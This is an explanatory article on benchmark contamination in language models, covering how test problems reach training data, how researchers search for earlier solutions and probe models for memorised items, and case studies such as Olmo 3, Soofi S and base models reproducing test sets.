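# Testing whether an AI model solved a problem or had already seen the solution

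## How a solution on the web can end up in a test score

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by processing vast amounts of text, much of it from the web. Developers publish their models' scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science, and mathematicians have begun to credit some models with proofs that no human had found. In either case, if a solution was already online, the model may have learned from it, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model could solve a problem with no published solution. To test for this, researchers search for earlier solutions, check models for traces of them, and set problems that are newly written, unpublished or unsolved.

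### Training data and benchmarks

Training begins with pre-training, the largest stage. The model receives the opening of a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable, and repeats this for the next token. The finished model contains only its parameters, not copies of the texts as files. It can still reproduce a few passages word for word, but most texts leave at most a faint influence. In post-training, developers tune the model on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as worked solutions to exercises. "Training data" means everything used in both stages, and the training cutoff is the date after which the developer collected no more web data for the model.

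A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the traditional method, which is to split the data in two, let model builders use the training part however they like, and rank the models on the test part. The results can have large consequences. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark whose poor results helped dry up funding for AI, and ImageNet, an image benchmark on which a neural network's success in 2012 set off the current AI boom.

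This method works only if the test problems stay out of the training data. That used to be easy because whoever designed a test generally specified the training set too. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this changed. Developers now choose their own training data and often don't disclose it, while other people write the tests and often put them online. Test problems can then get into training data in several ways. A program that collects web pages may pick up the benchmark's files from a public repository. The benchmark may consist of material that was already public. And anyone who runs the test through a developer's servers gives the developer the problems, which it may store and later train on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that anything a mathematician posts may also end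 up in training data.

The presence of test problems, their solutions or close equivalents in training data is usually called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories, which also contain the original human fixes. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the fix or the wording of the task for some problems, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

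### Four questions about one solution

The word "contamination" covers several different things, and an invented exercise helps to separate them. In how many ways can dominoes cover a board two squares high and eight squares wide? At the right-hand end, either one upright domino fills the last column, leaving a board seven wide, or two flat dominoes fill the last two columns, leaving a board six wide. So the count for each width is the sum of the counts for the previous two widths. From width one, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34, so the answer is 34.

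Suppose that a teacher put this exercise and its solution on a school website in 2019, and that a new model answers "34". The model may have recalled the number from the teacher's page. It may have adapted a similar puzzle. Or it may have worked the answer out along the lines above. The answer is the same in each case, and the model's written reasoning does not settle the matter either, since the page could have supplied the reasoning too. It is more useful to ask four separate questions:

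1. Does a solution exist in public?
2. Was it in the training data?
3. Did the model retain it?
4. Did it change the score?

The solution to the domino problem is public, but it may not have been in the training data, because the developer's collecting program may have missed the school website or a quality filter may have removed the page. Suppose the page did get in, and the model memorized it well enough to complete the teacher's text from the first line. The developer then trains the model again without the page or any other copy of the solution, and changes nothing else. If the original and retrained models both answer correctly in 98 out of 100 attempts, because the model can do this sort of counting anyway, then having seen the solution did not change the score.

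With a harder exercise, the retrained model might succeed in 5 attempts out of 100 and the original in 80, in which case the leaked page would account for nearly all of the original's success. SWE-bench Verified has tasks that look like this. One has hidden checks that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on this task that such a parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1 or 4.2. That information comes from the later code, and a solver with only the task description would have had to guess the parameter.

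In research mathematics, it can be hard to establish whether a public solution even exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI system's proof for one of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A forum participant with a record of finding forgotten solutions looked for an earlier one and found none, but the paper acknowledges that one may still exist. For problem 281, earlier proofs did turn up. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Terence Tao, a mathematician who follows these attempts closely, called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "rather different" from them. That difference is evidence against plain recall, but the article adds that the earlier proofs may still have influenced the model.

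Experiments also show that how well a model remembers test answers may not match how much they raise its score. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, an early and small language model, on Wikipedia together with film reviews and their correct ratings. They added a random half of the test reviews to the training data and kept the other half out. They measured retention by how much better the model filled in the missing rating for reviews from the included half, and then measured how much better it scored on those reviews after the usual tuning for the task. In one run the retention advantage was 15% and the score advantage was under 1%. When the reviews came early in training, the score advantage reached 17%, which was larger than the retention advantage. A recall test may therefore fail to show whether a model gained from having seen the answers.

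### Kinds of exposure

Training data can contain a full solution, part of one, or only the question. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) don't count the question alone as contamination, because they use the word only for leaks that give some signal of the correct answer. They still expect training on the questions to raise scores somewhat. Other researchers do count questions alone, so any percentage of "contaminated" problems that a developer reports depends on the definition used.

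The most obvious leak is training text that contains both the question and its answer. If the text contains the test problem word for word, apart from formatting, it is an exact duplicate. An answer without its question may help much less. A bare "34" on a web page doesn't help a model solve a problem about dominoes. In a summarization experiment by Palavalli and colleagues, models trained on the reference summaries without the documents did worse than models that had received no leak. A full proof without its problem statement would presumably help more than a bare answer.

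A web page may also solve an equivalent problem that is worded differently. One example is counting the ways to climb eight stairs, taking one or two at a time. The last move covers either one stair or two, so the same sum applies and the answer is again 34. A page that solves this puzzle also reveals the solution to the domino exercise, without mentioning dominoes. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such a text a semantic duplicate, defined as one where learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. A translation can have the same effect, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that counts it as contamination.

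The hardest case to classify is a lemma, an intermediate result, that leaves little of the problem to solve. For example, a page might prove the rule about adding the two previous counts but stop before width eight, leaving only a few additions. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate if it supplies the insight that the test problem needs. But a textbook chapter on counting by recurrence also helps with dominoes, and few people would call that a leak. Palavalli and colleagues explicitly exclude skill that a model has picked up from other examples of the same task. No sharp boundary separates the page with the rule from the textbook chapter. For a research problem, where the insight may be nearly all of the difficulty, two careful people could disagree about whether the same old paper contained the solution.

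Whether a leak affects a test score can depend on how closely the test problems match the leaked ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to thousands of copies of a mathematics test. Around a hundred copies raised scores to the maximum, but the gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

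### The exposure effect

The comparison between the original and retrained models lets us define the exposure effect of a solution as a model's score after training on it minus the score the model would have had otherwise. The effect is 98 − 98 = 0 percentage points in the easy version of the domino exercise and 80 − 5 = 75 percentage points in the harder exercise. The effect is counterfactual because any one model either trained on the solution or did not, so only one of the two scores can be observed.

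The idea comes from Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, and researchers still use their definition; *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it. For a training text x it reads:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

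The averages are over random choices of the rest of the training data and the randomness of training itself. To estimate them, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three collections of text, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent for about 300, so the same 400 models provided an estimate for every document in a collection. The score was the share of next tokens that a model predicted correctly, but the same reasoning applies to scores for solving problems.

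Easy texts tended to have small effects because the models predicted them well with or without exposure. The hardest texts also had small effects because even the models that trained on them failed to learn them. Texts of intermediate difficulty had the largest effects. A news item set entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A formulaic notice about stock options scored only 0.04 because the collection held many near-copies of it, so leaving one out changed little. A solution that appears on fifty websites could likewise show almost no effect when only one page is left out at a time. Measuring what the solution itself contributed requires removing all fifty pages and any reworded versions.

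The comparison model's training data also matters. Palavalli and colleagues trained some models on the test documents and others on an equal amount of similar material from outside the test. On summarization, the two groups improved by about the same amount, so most of the gain seems to have come from practice with that kind of text. If the first group had been compared only with models trained on neither, that gain would have looked like an effect of the leak.

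Magar and Schwartz avoided training a second model by comparing the model's results on two random halves of a test, only one of which it had trained on. This takes much less compute, but it underestimates the effect of training if training on one half also helps with the other. Spiesberger and colleagues saw this on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, where accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing them would have suggested that training had no effect.

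### From word overlap to new problems

Retraining the largest models just to settle such a question costs too much. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-3, which it introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It planned to remove overlaps between the training data and the tests before training, but a bug left some in, and training again was too expensive. A 2018 paper had already reported finding and removing a training document that overlapped with its test, and OpenAI had looked for overlaps after training GPT-2.

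The researchers fell back on a word-overlap check. They flagged every test problem that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" problems with its score on the whole benchmark. A clearly lower score on the clean problems would suggest that leaks had inflated the result. The check flagged more than half of the problems in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet removing the flagged problems hardly changed most scores.

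Some of the flags were harmless. The check flagged over 90% of the problems in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, but in every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, appeared to have leaked substantially, but the model's score on the clean part was within half a percent of its score on the whole. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the clean score was 3 points lower. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged problems were simply easier. They could not prove this, and marked the result with an asterisk. The whole method has this weakness, because clean and flagged problems may differ in difficulty as well as in whether the model has seen them.

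Outsiders usually cannot run such a check. Of the 30 developers that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024, four had released their training data and five had published overlap figures with a usable account of their method. Anyone with access to the model can instead give it new problems and see whether its score drops. OpenAI had reported a score for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and had found no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that in a later test GPT-4 solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and a gap like this is good evidence only if the old and new problems are equally hard. Researchers try to ensure this with matched tests, which they write to equal an older test in style and difficulty.

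The older approach remained in use. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) gathered 566 reports on whether particular benchmarks had leaked. They sorted the methods used into searches of the training data and probes of the model. Neither type of method measures a leak's effect on the score.

| Kind of test | Question it addresses |
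|---|---|
| Search of the web and the literature | Does a solution exist in public? |
| Search of the training data | Was it in the training data? |
| Asking the model to reproduce a solution | Did the model retain it? Close reproduction of a long, distinctive text is also strong evidence that it was in the training data. |
| Membership inference, a statistical attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text | Was it in the training data? The method works only if training left a detectable trace. |
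| Matched tests, and problems published after the training cutoff | Did exposure change the score? The answer is for a benchmark as a whole, not for a single problem. |
| Unpublished problems and open problems | Does a solution exist in public? The testers pick problems for which they believe the answer is no, so that there is nothing to leak. |
| Training models with and without planted solutions | Did it change the score? This measures the exposure effect directly, mostly in small models. |

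## Searching the web and training data for an earlier solution

The simplest way to test whether a model could have seen a solution is to look for one. Anyone can search the web, but outsiders can search the training data only if the developer has published it. Researchers have automated both kinds of search, but manual checks show that both miss some solutions.

### Searching the web

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early automated check that used Bing to find web pages containing a test question word for word. The check then looked up the addresses of those pages in the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied over 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and for Meta's LLaMA. Using the index avoided reading the archive itself, which grows by about 20 terabytes a month. The check covered only the years in which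 each developer had collected data, such as 2017 to 2020 for LLaMA.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, adapted this check for a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests. Their version works as follows:

1. The program sends the question and its correct answer to a search engine.
2. A language model reads the results and judges whether the test item appears in them, exactly or almost exactly.

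A page counts as a match only if it contains the item itself, not just the fact that answers it, because a model could not memorize the item from that fact alone. By this standard, a page with the stair-climbing puzzle would not match the domino exercise, even though it contains both the method and the answer.

To test the check, an annotator searched for 229 questions by hand on four search engines and found 54% of them. The best automated combination, Google's search API with GPT-5 as the judge, agreed with the annotator on 71% of the questions. When it reported a match, it was right 86% of the time. But the published figures imply that it found only about 56% of the questions that were online, and that more than a third of the questions for which it reported no match were online too. Balepur and colleagues attribute most of the misses to Google's API, which returns fewer pages than the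 public site. A simpler rule, which flagged a question whenever Google returned any result, did slightly better than GPT-5, so the search engine seems to limit the check more than the judge does.

The researchers then ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of the questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and 45% of those from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. It found almost none from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Questions from real exams turned up more often than others, many of them on flashcard and tutoring sites.

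The ten models did not consistently score higher on questions that the tool found online. On MMLU, they averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly worse on the questions found online. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, as they may have in GPT-3's overlap check. Removing the questions found online did not change the ranking of the ten models.

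The method uses the web as a proxy for training data, on the assumption that a question found online was probably in at least one model's training data. This can be wrong for a particular model, because the page may have gone up after the training cutoff, or the model may have trained on a page that has since disappeared. Even a page dated after the cutoff does not rule out that the model saw the text, which may be older than the page. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and derivative datasets. A newly set question can also closely match an older one online, as happened with a question from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

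### Searching open training data

When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it directly. They usually start with the 13-word overlap check that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Changing one word of the domino exercise can hide a copy from this search. "In how many ways can dominoes cover a board two squares high and eight squares wide?" has 16 words and so contains four runs of 13, all of which include "dominoes". If a web page has "tiles" instead, none of the runs match. A search for shared runs of 50 characters, the length that OpenAI used for GPT-4, would still find this copy if it counted spaces, because everything after "dominoes" is unchanged. Neither search would find the stair-climbing puzzle.

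To find texts that share a meaning but not a wording, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two texts can score high just because they are about the same topic, so a language model then checks whether one text in each of the closest pairs gives away the other.

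### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues applied this method to Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text by their count. This took two days on eight high-end processors. They compared these texts with four benchmarks: MBPP, short Python tasks for beginners; CodeForces, harder programming-contest problems; MuSR, from which they took the murder mysteries; and ZebraLogic, logic-grid puzzles.

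For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each of 100 texts was a semantic duplicate. These texts came from the most similar 0.1% in each of five datasets. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reviewed the flagged pairs and checked whether the training text supplied the algorithm that the test problem needed.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did about 76% of the CodeForces problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so a search that checked only the closest match would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

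In 63% of the duplicate CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of duplicate MBPP pairs, the two problems looked different but could be solved with the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string. The matching problem in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second.

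Other matches are less convincing. For an MBPP task that asks for the volume of a sphere, the search found a one-line function in the programming language C. The function returns the wrong volume because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. The judge still counted it as a match, since it compares tasks and does not test whether the solution works. Even if the function were correct, few people would call the formula for a sphere's volume a leaked test answer. The 100% figure for MBPP partly reflects how ordinary its tasks are, so the CodeForces figure is more informative.

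Standard filters removed very few of these duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The Olmo team had filtered its data before training, which probably removed some of the easiest matches, so the same filters might perform better on raw data. But the team's filtering missed exact copies. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training, which rewards correct answers. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the increase. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

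### How reliable the judge was

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. It identified at least 96% of the pairs with the same task. It did worse when the training text contained a more general task that included the test problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. Because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly added, and the search covered so little of the pre-training data, the researchers describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds.

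That conclusion depends on the second review. A problem counts as contaminated if even one of its candidates is a duplicate, so small error rates add up. In the MBPP sample, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If its errors were independent, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would get at least one false match with probability 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. This hardly matters for MBPP, because 90% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match. It matters more for CodeForces, where most of the duplicates came from further down the list. In the CodeForces sample, the judge accepted no unrelated pairs, but it accepted about 4% of the pairs in which the training text solved only part of the problem.

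### Training on duplicates

To test whether such duplicates help a model, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, meaning they continued its training on a small set of chosen examples. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. They generated the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, for example, they kept the logic of each mystery and had a language model write a new story around it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied worked solutions.

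Each benchmark also had a control, a different test meant to require similar skills. If training raised scores on the unseen half of the benchmark but not on the control, the researchers called the result shallow generalization, meaning the model had improved at the benchmark but not at the wider skill. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges where they tried several versions.

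| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
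| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The three benchmarks gave quite different results. On MuSR, scores rose equally on the seen and unseen halves, so having seen a particular mystery added almost nothing to having practised on similar ones. On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates helped and semantic duplicates mostly did not, but many of the "unseen" puzzles were not really unseen because of the earlier leak. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly with problems the model had seen. Semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points, but each score had a standard error of about 3.4 points, so some of that gain may be noise.

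Only MuSR shows large gains that stay within the benchmark, and its controls are weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a real improvement in reasoning about mysteries might not have shown up there. Even the closest text in the training data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to any MuSR problem. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of practice on murder mysteries in general. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by nearly 12 points, more than they raised the MBPP score itself, which looks like ordinary improvement at Python.

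A second experiment used a smaller share of duplicates. In the search, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts for an MBPP problem were duplicates, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this mixture scored higher on the unseen half than models trained on the original 10,000, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 11.4 for its successor Qwen3.5.

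Spiesberger and colleagues call this a realistic level of contamination, but it is probably high for a benchmark like MuSR. The rate comes from beginners' programming tasks, which people often write about, and because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The result for Olmo 3 is also less reliable than the other two. Midway through training there was no gap on the unseen half, and part of the final gap arose because the comparison model got worse.

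### Soofi S and the reworded GPQA questions

In a case from July 2026, semantic duplicates of test questions accidentally got into the training data of a released model. Soofi S is a German and English model built by a consortium of German research institutes and companies. Its training data included a collection called QA-base, which was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) discloses that QA-base also contained reworded questions from the test set of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, in English and in machine-translated German.

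GPQA has no practice questions, and its publishers distribute the whole test as a single file set with the default name "train". The consortium's program selected data by name, so it included the test in the training data. It included three other benchmarks for the same reason, though the consortium had not reported scores on them.

Nobody noticed the reworded questions during training, although the developers were tracking benchmark scores. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose from 32.3 to 43.4 in the later part of training. The rise was gradual, with no jump when the reworded questions were added, and scores on some clean benchmarks rose by similar amounts. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data in that phase. Outsiders found the questions after the release by reading the published dataset. According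 to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), members of the project cited this as evidence that openness works. They have a point, because a closed developer could have made the same mistake without outsiders finding out.

The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated its averages without them. How much of the 11-point rise came from the leak is still unknown. Droste and colleagues now select data from an approved list, which addresses the cause directly. They also screen the final training data for word overlap with their tests, but the results on Olmo 3 suggest that this screening would miss most reworded questions if another set got into the data.

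### What searches miss

Most obviously, a web search can miss pages that have disappeared. For example, a crawler may have saved a solution in 2019 from a course website that the university later took down. A search can also miss solutions in papers behind paywalls, since a search engine may show only the abstract. Old journals often survive only as scans, in which the formulas may not be searchable. Training data can include both paywalled and scanned material. Soofi S trained on large collections of text extracted from PDF files and on a licensed archive of 193 million newspaper and trade-press articles. The consortium is not allowed to redistribute that archive, so outsiders cannot search all of the training data even for this unusually open model.

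A search in English is unlikely to find a proof written in Russian or Hungarian. The model may still have been trained on an English version of that proof, because some training collections, including one used for Soofi S, contain machine translations of web pages in other languages. These translations may never have been on the web.

The same is true of synthetic data, which is text that developers generate with language models. Developers often have a model rewrite good web pages in several ways or turn them into questions and answers. If a page contains a solution, each rewrite adds a semantic duplicate of it. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training data to contain more such duplicates than Olmo 3's did. Developers may also have private material that no outside search covers, such as exercises written to order or users' questions.

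The hardest solutions to find are those described in different terms. The counts in the domino exercise are Fibonacci numbers, so searching for "Fibonacci" brings up thousands of pages even though searching for "dominoes" may find nothing. Scholars of Indian poetry worked out the same numbers many centuries ago by counting the rhythms that short and long syllables can form. In research mathematics, a problem may be a special case of a theorem from another field whose author never mentioned the problem. People who search the literature on Erdős problems regularly run into this. Embeddings help only if the collection being searched contains the relevant text.

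### The arithmetic of a failed search

A search that finds nothing makes it less likely that an earlier solution exists. How much less likely depends on p, the probability before the search that a public solution exists, and on s, the fraction of existing solutions that such a search finds. If no public solution exists, the search finds nothing, assuming that someone checks each apparent hit.

Take 100 problems with p = 0.3 and s = 0.8. About 30 of them have a public solution. The search finds 24 of these and misses 6. It also finds nothing for the 70 problems without a solution, so it comes back empty 76 times in all. In 6 of those 76 cases a solution exists after all, which is about 8%. In general, the remaining probability is:

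p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The table shows how this varies.

| Probability before the search (p) | Search finds 50% | Search finds 80% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 43% | 23% | 7% |

Both inputs are hard to estimate. For a textbook-style exercise, p is close to 1, so even a thorough search that finds nothing should not persuade anyone that the exercise is new. For a research problem that specialists have worked on for decades, p may be low, but a specialist and a sceptic could reasonably disagree about it. Researchers can measure s only on solutions that someone eventually found, and those are probably the easier ones to find. If s were only 56%, as with BenchMarker, the 8% in the example would become 16%. BenchMarker was used to look for near-exact copies of test questions, which should be easier to find than an old proof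 in different notation.

Repeating a search helps less than one might expect, because searches tend to miss the same solutions. If their misses were unrelated, two searches that each found 80% of existing solutions would together miss only 4%, and the second would lower the probability that an earlier solution exists from 8% to under 2%. Suppose instead that half of the existing solutions are easy to find, so that any search has a 95% chance of finding them, and that the other half are under another name or in another language, with a chance of only 20%. One failed search then lowers the probability from 30% to about 15%, and a second search of the same kind lowers it only to 12%, because a solution that the first search missed is almost certainly in the hard half. Lowering the probability much further requires a different kind of search, such as asking a specialist in a neighbouring field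 or looking through the literature in another language.

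## Probing the model for traces of a solution it has seen

When a developer keeps its training data private, researchers can look for traces of that data in the model. They give the model part of a test and check whether it supplies the rest, or they measure the probability it assigns to the published text.

### Completing a half-given problem

The simplest probe is to give the model the opening of a test problem and compare what it writes next with the real ending. For the domino exercise, the input might be "In how many ways can dominoes cover a board two". If the model continues "squares high and eight squares wide?", it has produced the number eight, which the opening does not contain. But the model could plausibly have guessed eight, so one such match would prove little.

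Anand (2026) recounts a much stronger result in *How Much Is Left Matters*. Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model reproduced the rest of the text exactly for 54.6% of them, but it did so for almost none of the problems published after its training cutoff.

Anand then measured how often this kind of probe gives wrong results. He gave seven open models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and always took the most probable next token. An exact match required the model to reproduce the rest of the problem word for word. He also used a looser measure, ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and flagged a problem if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. As problems the models could not have seen, he used 60 from the 2025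 and 2026 AIME contests. The 2026 contest came after all seven models, but the 2025 contest came after only four of them.

With 40% or 60% of the text given, exact matching produced no false positives. With 80% given, it flagged 8.6% of the attempts, and 6.2% of those on the 2026 problems. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the cut. On MATH-500, the looser measure flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Stock phrases explained about a fifth of the flags. In most other cases, the ending seems to have been predictable from the opening, for example because it named a quantity already defined there.

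Other developers' models can serve as a control because they should complete a predictable ending just as easily. Anand therefore counted a flag only if the other families' models did badly on the same problem. At a 60% cut, this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. The rate was 5.8% for a smaller Qwen2.5 model and 1.6% or less for the other five models. The correction would also hide a leak that had reached every developer's training data.

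Even a long exact completion doesn't prove that a model was trained on the text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed from a model's training data texts that it could complete, and found that a model trained without them could still complete some. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment, the researchers looked for training texts where the model, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly, then removed every exact copy of 1,000 such texts from the data. Many of the texts that the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the texts that a model could still complete after stricter filtering included a run of calendar dates, the letters of the alphabet and the terms of the first American presidents. A model could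 produce any of these without having seen the particular page, but it is much harder to explain how it could reproduce a typing error or an arbitrary number from a test problem without having seen a copy.

### Letting a base model write on

A base model, which has had only pre-training, continues whatever text it receives. To test one, researchers usually give it a few solved examples and then a question, and cut off the output after the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study from November, removed the cut-off and let four Chinese base models keep writing. Models are expected to produce more questions and answers, because the prompt uses that format. But if a model writes out other items from the same test, those items cannot have come from the prompt.

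The researchers ran this probe on 20 benchmarks and counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no rewording. For the programming tests, the output had to include the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. The table gives the percentage of items counted as leaked on six of the benchmarks.

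| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

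After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in their published order, including the original's misspelling "examble". MiMo reproduced the same misspelling. In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions ERNIE wrote matched the test completely. Chance and general skill cannot plausibly explain this, so the test files, or pages that list the items in the same order, must have been in the training data. The probe doesn't show whether anyone put them there on purpose, and the Soofi S case shows how a default file name can be enough to let test items in by accident.

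WinoGrande's format can explain its figures. The sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models had similar rates, and the study does not treat these matches as leaks.

The strict rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough checks, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the benchmark's questions. Only 6.1% counted as leaked, because ERNIE's output for the rest did not include HumanEval+'s own reference solutions. According to the study, a leak rate of zero does not mean the training data was clean.

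### Rescoring without the leaked items

To measure how much the models' scores depended on these items, the researchers marked every leaked item wrong but kept it in the total. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo's fell from 80.0 to 75.0. DeepSeek's and Hy3's fell by only 1.5 and 1.3 points, and over a third of that loss came from the WinoGrande matches.

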